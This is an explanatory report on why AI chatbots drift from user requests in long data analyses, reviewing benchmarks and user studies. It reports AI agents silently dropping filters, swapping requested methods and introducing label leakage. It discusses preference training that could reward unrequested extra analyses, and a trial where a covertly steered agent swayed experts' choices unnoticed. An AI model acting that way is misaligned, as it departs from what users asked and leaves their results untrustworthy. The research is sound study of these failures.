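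Three AI judges then voted on 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges put more weight on validation and statistical support than people did. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This comparison favours the judges because they also decided which report was more correct, and 15 out of 37 is not clearly different from half.

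Such preferences plausibly reward unsolicited analysis, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. They did not record which charts and models the users had requested. If someone asks for a full analysis, a more complete report may fit the request better. A fair test would give people a narrow request and two correct answers, one with extra analyses, and see which they preferred.

Sun and colleagues propose using their votes to build reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. If voters favour extra charts whether or not anyone requested them, a chatbot trained this way could learn to add them to every answer. It might also learn to run more tests, because each test is another chance to find something worth charting.

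## How much worse does it get as the conversation lengthens, and why?

A wrong filter or definition usually does more damage in a long analysis than in a short one, because more of the later results can depend on it. In LongDS-Bench, which provides the most direct measurements, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a conversation. The number of turns probably explains only part of that fall, because later turns also rely on more earlier work, some of which is wrong.

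### A benchmark of 33-turn analyses

Xu and colleagues built the benchmark in 2026 from data analysis notebooks published on Kaggle. They wrote three conversations by hand, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex convert other notebooks in the same way, and reviewed the results. The final set has 68 conversations and 2,225 turns, about 33 per conversation, on subjects such as university rankings, restaurant orders and earthquakes. Each turn asks for specific figures, and reference code produces the correct answer.

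The user's messages are scripted in advance and include no objections to wrong answers, so a mistake at turn 5 remains unless the model corrects it. A real user would catch some of these mistakes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers, giving each one point if every requested value was right and zero otherwise. If the reference value was 0.125, an answer of 0.12 scored zero, though turns that involved training a model could have a small tolerance. People checked 450 of these verdicts and agreed with 93%. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, DeepSeek had accepted an answer that the person considered wrong.

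A model's overall score is its share of correct turns in each conversation, averaged over the 68 conversations. The models worked in a Python session that kept its variables, with up to 40 steps per turn.

| Model | Average score | Steps per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 133 |

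With only 68 conversations, the ranking of the top models is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41.8% to 55.0% for Gemini and from 36.1% to 50.9% for GPT-5.4. Scores also varied widely by subject, with GPT-5.4 scoring 78% in education but 29% in geoscience. Claude took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 and scored slightly lower, so taking more steps did not reliably improve accuracy.

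The software a model runs in may matter too. On a sample of 12 conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex and 57.0% in the benchmark's standard set-up. The Codex runs used a high reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference.

### Requests that revise earlier work

One of the conversations is a 36-turn analysis of which markets offer Netflix the best opportunities. It includes the benchmark's four main types of request. The last column gives accuracy for each type across all 68 conversations and five models.

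| Type of request | Effect on the analysis | Netflix example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Creates something that later turns reuse | Turn 1 builds working tables from the raw files | 44.4% |
| Update | Changes the current version for later turns | Turn 2 adds the first candidate markets | 32.2% |
| Temporary change | Applies to one turn only | Turn 18 tries another cutoff for long films | 28.5% |
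| Return to an earlier version | Uses a version that has since changed | Turn 24 goes back to the scores from turn 12 | 22.2% |

Turn 24 shows why returning to an earlier version is difficult. By then, the market scores include a penalty for relying on too few directors. The user wants to see the effect of that penalty, so the model has to combine the top markets from turn 23 with the unpenalised scores from turn 12. If its code overwrote those scores when it added the penalty, the model has to rebuild them from the conversation.

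All five models did worst on this type of request, and even Gemini answered only 33% correctly. But the types also differ in difficulty for other reasons. On average, 8.6 turns per conversation combine two or more of these operations, so a low score can also reflect the difficulty of combining them.

### How one wrong result spreads

Suppose the hospital's chatbot has added the children back into the data and reports a readmission rate of 26.7%, when the adult rate is 31%. Three turns later, the user asks how the surgical ward compares. The ward's adult readmission rate is 29%. The chatbot correctly subtracts 26.7 from 29 and reports that the ward is 2.3 points above the hospital's average, when it is actually 2 points below the average for adults.

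Xu and colleagues define a cascade error as a step that is done correctly but gives a wrong result because it uses an earlier wrong result. They group cascade errors with two other failures that arise in long analyses. In a state management error, the model selects, updates or restores the wrong version of something. In a context memory error, it fails to recall or use relevant information from earlier in the conversation.

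Together, these three types of error made up from 52% of wrong turns for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. Cascade errors were the largest group, and memory errors were the smallest of the three. The other wrong turns were more ordinary mistakes in coding, statistics, planning or following the current request.

These percentages are shares of wrong turns, not of separate mistakes. A faulty table at turn 4 could make 20 later answers wrong, and each would count as a cascade error even if the original cause was a simple coding bug. The large share of cascade errors therefore means that one mistake can spoil a lot of later work, not that models rarely make ordinary mistakes.

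Models also took fewer steps per turn as the analysis went on, with the average falling by 4.3 between early and late turns. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on saved results and checked less, which would make early errors harder to catch. But a competent analyst would also need fewer steps once the data was loaded and clean, so the decline is weak evidence that the models checked less.

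Faulty tables in memory were probably not the main problem, because clearing GPT-5.4's code environment only slightly helped the analyses that were going badly. It also hurt those that were going well. One plausible reason for the small benefit is that the model had to rebuild its work from the conversation, which still contained the old definitions and wrong answers.

The experiment tested only GPT-5.4 and left out five analyses in which the model had answered at most one turn correctly. The choice of when to clear the environment also depended partly on the model's earlier accuracy. Still, the results suggest that saved work causes some errors, even though the model needs it.

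### Later turns are also harder

The 47-point fall cannot be attributed to length alone, because later requests also differ from earlier ones. Early requests have little previous work to depend on. On average across the benchmark, a turn depends directly on 2.9 earlier turns, the furthest of them 11.3 turns back. Accuracy fell as the number of these turns or the distance to the furthest one grew. The type of request changes too, since a user cannot return to an earlier version until there is one.

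It also matters that Xu and colleagues removed the reminders from the requests, although each answer could still be worked out from the conversation. A user who writes "adults only, 30-day readmissions" in every message would probably see a smaller fall.

The researchers report the effects of position, dependencies and request type separately, so their results do not show how much each contributes. A better test would put the same request at turn 5 and at turn 30, with unrelated requests in between. If accuracy were lower at turn 30, conversation length would be a likely cause.

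### One request in several messages

Another way to isolate the effect of a conversation is to keep the task the same and change only how the user delivers it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits each of about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each remaining piece adds one detail. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them.

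The tests covered 15 models and six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per turn. Each conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

Laban and colleagues summarise their result as a fall from about 90% when the model receives the whole instruction in one message to 65% in conversation, a loss of 28% of the original score. Their detailed results show a larger average loss of 39% across models and tasks. Both figures may understate the problem, because a model in a conversation could make several attempts and receive credit for its best one. Laban and colleagues note this advantage in the version published at a 2026 conference.

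A control ruled out the wording as the main cause. When the models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the pieces evidently contained the necessary information and the models could usually use it in that form.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which made it possible to separate two kinds of loss. With S as the set of ten scores:

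aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs of the same instruction. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by about 16% but more than doubled unreliability, which averaged about 50 points.

The measure makes the problem look more like inconsistency than a plain success rate would. A database query scores either 0 or 100, so if a model succeeds in ten out of ten runs with the full instruction and three out of ten in conversation, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Most users would say that the model had become much worse.

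GPT-4o became much less reliable once an instruction was spread over two messages instead of one. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into between one and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The researchers concluded that splitting instructions into more than two pieces made little further difference, but GPT-4o's figures suggest that it did some harm.

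### Database queries written too early

The database task is the closest of the six to data analysis, and it had the steepest fall. It used 107 questions from Spider, a public collection of database questions, after excluding the easiest. In one, the user wants the names of stores that have more products than the average store. In the split version, the user first asks for large stores. In later messages, the user explains that size means the number of products, that "large" means above the average across all stores, and that only the names are needed.

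The researchers gave the model the database's structure but not its contents. They ran each query on several test databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of the reference query on all of them.

| Model | Original question | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 94.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3% | 95.5% | 51.3% |
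| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.9% | 81.5% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.0% | 86.5% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 92.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% |
| Average of all 15 models | 87.6% | 80.9% | 35.6% |

Of the average 52-point loss, about 7 points came from the rewording and 45 from spreading the question over several turns. The rewording mattered more here than across all six tasks, especially for Claude.

Laban and colleagues found that models usually wrote a query at the first turn, before the user had explained what "large" meant, so the query had to contain a guess. The models then tended to build on their earlier queries, and each attempt was longer than the last. Even the correct queries averaged 129 characters, 14% more than the 113 for queries written from the full question.

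A guess that survives in this way leaves a condition in the final query that the user never set, which is the reverse of dropping a filter. The user may assume that their later explanation replaced the guess. In conversational data analysis, a chatbot could make the same mistake by choosing a cutoff for "large" at turn 1 and keeping it in the code after the user defines the word at turn 3.

Conversations with early answers also scored lower in the Python and arithmetic tasks, where the timing of the first attempt varied more. The average score was 30.9% when the first attempt came in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it came in the final fifth. Answering early may not have caused the lower scores, because the problems that prompted early answers may have differed in other ways.

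### Results for newer models

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. A February 2026 news article in The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%. The simulated users only added information, and according to The Decoder, the drop would probably be steeper with users who change their minds. The low scores for updates in LongDS-Bench fit that expectation.

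Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent replication, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-14B and the older GPT-4o. They scored the final answer instead of the best one, which is closer to what a user would end up with.

In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, about a third, the model did clearly worse in conversation than with a single message. It either succeeded with the full instruction and failed in conversation or, on tasks with graded scores, lost at least 10 points. The count does not subtract cases where the model did better in conversation. The size of the loss varied by model and task, and the models that did best with a single message did not necessarily lose the least in conversation.

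These replications show that the problem was not confined to the 2025 models. They are weaker evidence of how a current chatbot would do in a 30-turn data analysis, because the tasks are short and the models do not work on a dataset in a saved code session.

### The effect of earlier replies

As a conversation lengthens, the model's own guesses and mistakes accumulate along with the text. Several experiments suggest that these earlier replies cause much of the decline in performance.

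Extra turns had no clear effect when each piece of work could stand alone. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, either all at once or two sentences at a time, and the scores were about the same. In Kruthof's study of research proposals, extra turns in which the user mostly wrote "Continue." also had no noticeable effect on how well models followed a brief.

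Repeating the user's requirements only partly repaired the database, Python, arithmetic and software-command tasks. The table shows average scores on these four tasks.

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3% | 61.8% |
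| One piece per turn, then a final message with every piece | 76.6% | 66.5% |

Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. A final summary recovered about half of the loss. The summary gave the models everything they needed in one message, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces without a prior conversation. Forgetting the user's requirements is unlikely to explain that gap. The summary message also told the model that its previous answers were wrong, which a real user may not know.

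Li and colleagues tested the influence of earlier replies more directly. They took completed conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is small compared with the overall loss, so earlier replies are only part of the explanation, and they may be useful in some conversations.

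They then checked whether the benefit came from having less text to read. In 264 conversations, they compared the short replacement with a version that repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The gains were almost identical, at 6.9 and 6.8 points, so the benefit came from removing the replies' content, and shortening them added almost nothing.

Models retain the ability to do these tasks in conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five older open models that had lost at least 31% of their performance when arithmetic problems were split across messages. Each model learned to wait until it had enough information, and then to match the answers it gave when the same information arrived in one message. No stronger model supplied the final answers. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance,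 and a little further training closed most of the gap on database queries too. This suggests that much of the loss comes from habits such as answering too early, at least in small models and simulated conversations.

Length could still have an effect in very long conversations. Most of the split instructions fit within 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far less than a long analysis full of code and tables. Some evidence also suggests that models neglect the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By turn 8, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 8% were to those from turn 2 or turn 3. Models might similarly neglect a filter that the user set at turn 2, although they can often repeat a requirement that they fail to apply.

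### What 98% reliability per turn means

Even a small error rate adds up over a long analysis. If a chatbot has a 98% chance of getting each turn right and errors are independent, the chance of 30 correct turns is

0.98³⁰ = 0.55.

Only 55% of 30-turn analyses would be free of error.

| Reliability per turn | Error-free after 10 turns | Error-free after 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
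| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

In LongDS-Bench, accuracy falls as the conversation lengthens, and the evidence suggests this is both because later turns are harder and because earlier errors carry over. If errors were equally likely at every turn and independent of earlier errors, the chatbot would be as accurate at turn 30 as at turn 1.

When mistakes carry over to later turns, a flawed analysis contains more wrong answers. In the extreme case, the first mistake makes every later answer wrong. If the chatbot has a 2% chance of making that first mistake at each turn, 55% of 30-turn analyses are error-free. That share is the same as with independent errors, because nothing carries over until there is a mistake. But a flawed analysis has 17 wrong turns on average, compared with 1.3 if errors are independent, and the chance of a correct answer at turn 30 is 55% rather than 98%.

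For the same reason, the calculation can mislead if the 98% comes from a benchmark's average score. Over 30 turns, that score means an average of 0.6 wrong turns per analysis. If errors are independent, 45% of analyses contain at least one. If errors come in runs of 17, only about 3.5% of analyses are affected, but most of the turns in those analyses are wrong. Both patterns produce the same average score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

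Real analyses fall between these extremes. A later question may not depend on the faulty result, and a model that goes back to the raw file may remove an error without detecting it. Some datasets also cause far more errors than others, so errors cluster in particular conversations.

Li and colleagues found experimental evidence of carry-over. They selected 237 conversations that had scored worse than the single-message version, replaced one of the model's earlier replies at a time with "Acknowledged", and let the model continue with the same user messages. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations, at least one improved the final score. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, replacing a single reply could turn failure into success.

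Those percentages partly reflect repeated attempts, since each conversation had originally failed and was then rerun about six times. As a control, the researchers also reran some of the Qwen3-14B conversations without editing any replies. The edited versions still improved more on average, so at least some of the final failures depended on what the model had written several turns earlier.

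## Why do users miss these changes?

To catch a silent change, a user has to remember the specification, find the turn that set the relevant part, read the code behind the current result, and compare the two. In the hospital example, a user who sees the 26.7% readmission rate at turn 9 has to remember that the analysis should cover only adults, confirm this in turn 2, see that the new script reloads the whole file, and realise that this brings the children back.

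A user who fails at any one of the four steps misses the change. If they succeeded at each step 80% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would catch 41% (0.8⁴) of the changes in the replies they checked. If they checked only one reply in five, they would catch about 8% of all changes. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how a user who is fairly good at every step can still miss most changes.

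### Remembering the specification

By turn 9, the specification is usually spread across several messages. The user may have set an age filter at turn 2, defined readmission at turn 4 and revised that definition at turn 7. They then have to remember the latest version of each.

People can lose track of much less than that. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset had no column recording who had left, which was noted in the written brief, so participants had to construct a substitute.

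Afterwards, 8 of the 20 participants could not say whether the data recorded who had left. They included three of the eight participants whom the researchers classed as experts based on self-rated data-science experience. Nine participants had started by pasting the brief into the agent. Two of them, both designers, handed in notebooks with every required part but scored zero on the questions about how their own analysis worked.

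Users can evidently paste a request without taking it in. But someone else had written this brief, and a user who typed "adults only" themselves would probably remember it better, at least on the same day.

### Finding the turn that set it

A user who remembers an age filter may still need its exact wording, for instance to check whether it included 18-year-olds. In *I Need to Find That One Chart*, Gu, Palani and Setlur (2026) studied ten data workers who returned to their own analytical conversations at least a week later. The conversations averaged 29.5 turns, about 22 of which contained code. The chatbot's replies were about 13 times as long as the users' questions. At that ratio, most of the specification is in the roughly 7% of the text that the user wrote.

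All ten participants needed to reorient themselves when they came back. They then summarised the analysis for two readers, a non-technical executive and a technical analyst. One participant warned a colleague to check that values filled in with the mean had been removed. The warning was sensible, because such values can make a result look far more certain than it is. But it left the colleague to find out whether the values had been removed, which the participant had not established from the conversation.

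Changes are hard to spot partly because a chat keeps everything in the order it happened. An analyst can delete false starts and reorder the cells in a notebook before sharing it, but an abandoned definition stays in a chat transcript along with its replacement. A user who searches for "readmitted" finds both and has to work out which one applies.

Participants in Gu, Palani and Setlur's study often used charts and other visual cues to find their place in a conversation. These cues may help less with a data filter, which often appears only as a line of code. Participants also had a prototype that let them filter the conversation and move between summaries and details. The task would probably be harder in a standard chat window, where users can only scroll or search for keywords. The study examined how people revisit conversations and did not measure error detection, so it does not show how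 many changes participants overlooked.

### Reading the code

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) studied checking more directly by asking 22 professional analysts to verify analyses that an AI had produced from real datasets. Each participant saw the original request, presented as an intern's prompt, and the AI's explanation, code, intermediate tables and summary charts. They could not ask the AI further questions.

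The analysts often checked the procedure first, reading the explanation and code to find out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they checked whether the data made sense. They also used the tables to follow the steps, so the two kinds of checking overlapped.

Users can reasonably wait until something looks wrong before they examine the data closely, but they may then miss silent changes. In most of the failed DS-STAR runs, nothing looked wrong at first.

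The paper opens with an invented example. An analyst asks an AI how many items bought in November were returned, and it answers five. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues who did the analysis themselves got two, because they counted distinct products and the AI counted units. "Items" could mean either, so the AI filled a gap in the request rather than overriding an instruction. The analyst discovers the difference only by comparing answers with colleagues who did the same analysis, which few users can do.

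The experiment was done in the early days of chatbots that run code, and the models have changed a great deal since. The participants' task was also easier than checking a real conversation, because they knew their job was to verify the work and had the request in front of them, so they did not have to remember it or search for it.

In a long conversation, the newest code may not even contain the mistake. Suppose that at turn 10 the hospital asks for readmission rates by ward, and the chatbot runs this line:

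`df.groupby("ward")["readmitted"].mean()`

A user who reads only the turn-10 code will find nothing wrong with it, but `df` has included the children since the reload at turn 9. To see the problem, they have to trace `df` back to where it was last loaded or filtered, which could be many turns earlier.

Some users do not read the code at all, even if they could. One data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said that in daily work "we just look at the summaries and markdowns". Another said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." A software engineer found it hard to follow code that arrived in large blocks, let alone fix it. After the session, four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices. (The others had not reached that stage.) Relying on the chatbot's summary instead is risky, because it may mention a problem that the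 code does not address.

### Comparing the result with the request

Even users who have both the request and the code still have to notice that the two conflict. In the employee study, most of the participants who built a model did not notice a serious flaw in it.

In the hospital example, suppose the file had no readmission column, and the chatbot made one by labelling every severely ill patient over 75 as "readmitted". A model trained to predict that label from age and severity would be right almost every time, but only because it had reproduced the chatbot's rule. It would reveal nothing about which patients come back. This is a form of label leakage, in which the information used to make a prediction already contains the answer.

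When the researchers tried the employee task in advance, the agent introduced label leakage by default and reported accuracy of about 0.90 or higher. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had label leakage in it, and none of those 11 noticed. Only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it.

Some participants tried to check. One asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements, and another had agents critique each other's work. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither caught the leak. Two others read closely, one of them line by line. The other kept reading despite saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." Both readers scored 38% on the researchers' measure of whether the analysis was valid, below the novices' average of 50%.

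The leak came from a poor choice on something participants' instructions had left open, so it didn't violate any of those instructions. The sessions were also too short to show drift. The study is therefore evidence about whether people notice a hidden flaw in work that looks finished, not about how often they miss that a chatbot has dropped a filter they asked for.

A second part of the study is closer to that question. Ma and colleagues gave the same 20 people a plan and a notebook with planted flaws, and asked them to improve one and evaluate the other without AI. The analysis was about whether employees who had adopted Copilot collaborated differently. About 70% of participants caught a step that would have removed everyone who had not adopted Copilot, leaving no comparison group.

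Another flaw was in the results. The notebook reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, but the text beside them explained what a negative correlation would mean instead of stating that there was practically no relationship. None of the participants caught this.

More than half of the participants caught most of the flaws that were written out in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the evidence. The unwanted filter was in the first group because the text described it. A filter that the chatbot drops without saying so probably belongs in the second, because the reply still refers to adults and the user can only notice the problem by comparing that description with a row count or a line of code.

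These results come from one company and one task, and the researchers present them as a source of hypotheses. Still, the participants in the second part knew they were looking for flaws, while users in the middle of a conversation often aren't looking for any.

### Noticing a choice and agreeing with it

A user may also notice the chatbot's choice and go along with it. People usually assume that experts working with an agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The underlying paper tested that assumption.

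Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Participants used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand it or end it. Along the way they faced four decisions, each with two defensible options:

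- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs;
- compare how farms changed after joining, or compare farms with each other and adjust for their differences;
- estimate the effect for farms that had joined or for all members;
- give every farm equal weight or give more weight to those that produce more.

Participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a hidden instruction to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

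Participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. For the choice of outcome measure alone, the figure was 92% (Zhang and Coston). Participants who already favoured one option were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's stated preference about the recommendation shifted it by an estimated 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

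The trial measured agreement, so it cannot show whether experts overlook silent changes. The agent argued openly for its preferred options, and only the coin flip was hidden. Both options were defensible, so there was no mistake to catch. Participants later recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they mostly knew what their analysis did.

Users were worse at explaining where those decisions had come from. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026) worries in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

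Drift does not include changes the user knowingly accepted. But users who can't remember where a choice came from may also have trouble telling a definition they agreed to from one the chatbot introduced without asking. For example, an analyst might want yield per hectare at turn 1 but believe by turn 12 that they had always preferred yield relative to costs. If they then checked the code against their memory, the changed definition would look correct. The trial did not test this, and its sessions lasted only about an hour, but its results make it plausible.

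### Satisfied users and failed tasks

User ratings are unlikely to reveal many silent changes, because people can only complain about problems they have noticed. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects more than a rating. For two weeks, 26 college students used ChatGPT as they normally would. They submitted conversations of their choice, with notes on what they had wanted and how it had gone, and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5.

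The 194 conversations that the researchers could analyse had an average score of 4.19, but 23.1% of them failed to meet the student's goal. The average can be this high despite that many failures if, for example, the failed conversations averaged 3 and the others 4.55.

The students' notes therefore added information that an average rating would have hidden and a transcript might not contain, such as whether an answer was usable for its purpose. But the researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, and did not infer failures from transcripts. If ChatGPT dropped a filter and the student was happy with the result, the conversation counted as a success. The 23.1% figure thus leaves out the errors that users miss. It also covers coursework, writing, everyday questions and technical tasks, so it is not a rate for data analysis.

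Students reported failure 2.5 times as often in multi-turn conversations as in single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues interpret a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, since people keep going when the first answer doesn't work. If so, many of these conversations were long because the user had noticed a problem. When a chatbot makes a change without saying so, the user has no such reason to continue.

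A user's confidence is also a poor guide to the quality of an analysis. In the employee study, participants who trusted AI more before the session tended to be more confident in the result afterwards (correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their notebooks clearly more complete or more valid.

### What expertise and quick checks do catch

Users do catch some changes when they know what the code should contain. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, for example, a data scientist spotted the missing standardisation. This knowledge also seems to have helped in the employee study, where both people who recognised or avoided the leak were data scientists. On average, experts scored 51% on the questions about their own analysis and novices scored 22%.

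Expertise helped only when people applied it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on those questions. One of them had given the work to three subagents (additional agents working on parts of the task) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Among participants who built a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices missed the leak, but these groups are too small to show a real difference.

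Checking also left less time to finish the task. Participants who understood their analysis well had completed about 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the rest. The company that used this task in hiring had given candidates several days, without AI. With more than 30 minutes, some of the 11 might have found the leak, so the results probably apply more to hurried work than to careful work.

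In larger-scale research on Claude Code sessions, Anthropic also found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. However, Anthropic counted a session as successful when there was verifiable evidence that the person had achieved their aim, such as passing tests or saved work. An analysis that wrongly includes children could produce the same evidence, because it can still run, pass a test of the code and be saved.

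In the farming trial, serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and only 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). This is another reason not to be too pessimistic, since experts working alone also make mistakes that nobody notices. But the comparison group was just 11 people who had chosen not to use AI, according to another Chinese outlet, 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The percentages amount to about six flawed analyses without AI and three with it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agent may also have made fewer errors in the first place, without the experts catching any of them.

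How much a quick look at the result can catch depends on the change. The hospital examples give a rough idea.

| Departure | What the user sees | Chance of catching it from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages replace the regression | A table with no odds ratio | Good, if the user knows what a regression reports |
| The reference category switches | An odds ratio of 2.3 instead of 0.44 | Good, if the user remembers the earlier figure |
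| The chatbot deletes the 28-day stay | An average of 3.6 days instead of 6.0 | Fair, if the user knows the ward |
| Children return to the data | A rate of 26.7% instead of 31% | Poor, because both rates are believable |

These ratings are reasoned guesses, not measurements. They also assume that users have an expectation to compare the result with, and that expectation can mislead them. A manager who believes the hospital's phone calls work would probably question an odds ratio of 1.32 and might discover that the chatbot had left out severity. A manager who suspects the calls are a waste of money has less reason to check. Similarly, the near-perfect accuracy in the employee study was a warning sign to anyone who knew how hard it is to predict resignations, but it could look like success to someone hoping for a working prototype.

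## What keeps an analysis to what the user asked for?

Users can prevent some departures by making more specific requests, and can expose others by writing down what a correct result should look like. Software can do some of this work by recording the filters and definitions currently in use or by checking each step against the data. These remedies catch different departures, and some require a lot of computing time or attention from the user.

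### More specific requests

*ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics* (Ruta, Gaidici and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the detail in a request matters. The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-4) a file of data on 2,740 hospital patients and eight research questions, such as whether total charges differed between men and women. Each question had one expected statistical test. They wrote every question at three levels of detail and tried each version ten times in new conversations, for 80 attempts per level.

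| Level | Content of the request | Chose the expected test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The question, the variables and a list of tasks | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Intermediate | The same, plus how to clean the data and check a test's assumptions | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Advanced | The same, plus a suggested test | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Most of the improvement came before the request named a test. On the question about charges, ChatGPT chose the wrong test in all ten Basic attempts and the expected test in all ten Intermediate attempts.

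Basic requests left the choice of test to ChatGPT, so a wrong test there was a poor choice rather than a departure from the request. Advanced requests suggested a test, so they give better evidence of whether ChatGPT substitutes its own method. It used a different test from the suggested one in 5 of those 80 attempts. However, the list of tasks included looking for an alternative if a test's assumptions failed, so some of these changes may have been attempts to follow instructions.

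Choosing the right test did not guarantee the right result. One question called for a chi-squared test, which checks whether two categories are related. ChatGPT chose this test in all ten Basic attempts but got the wrong result each time, because it left on a small-sample correction that the Python function applies by default. The more detailed requests asked ChatGPT to state and justify the function's settings, and the number of correct results rose to 7 of 10 and then 10 of 10.

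Ruta and colleagues also recommend running each analysis at least three times. Repetition can reveal a choice that varies between runs, but it would not have exposed the chi-squared error, which was the same every time.

The percentages are out of date because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. The scoring was also strict in counting an attempt as a failure if ChatGPT asked the user a question. Every attempt was a single request, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot still follows a detailed instruction at turn 20.

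### A written specification

A short specification kept outside the chat puts the user's requirements in one place. The one below is for the discount example, where the requested regression gives an odds ratio of 0.67 and plain percentages give 1.80. In this version, the customer file also contains 100 trial accounts that the company wants to leave out.

| Part | Specification | Departure it would expose |
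|---|---|---|
| Rows | One row per customer, 2,000 in the file | A faulty join repeats customers, and the count rises above 2,000 |
| Filter | Leave out trial accounts, so 1,900 customers remain | The chatbot reloads the file, and the count returns to 2,000 |
| Outcome | "Left" means cancelled within 12 months, as 540 customers did | The chatbot counts later cancellations too, and the 540 changes |
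| Model | Logistic regression, `left ~ discount + new` | Percentages replace the model, or `new` disappears from the formula |
| Reference groups | No discount, long-standing | The reference switches, and the odds ratio becomes 1.5 |
| Missing data | Leave out customers whose tenure is blank and report how many | The chatbot fills in the blanks or drops customers with gaps in other columns |
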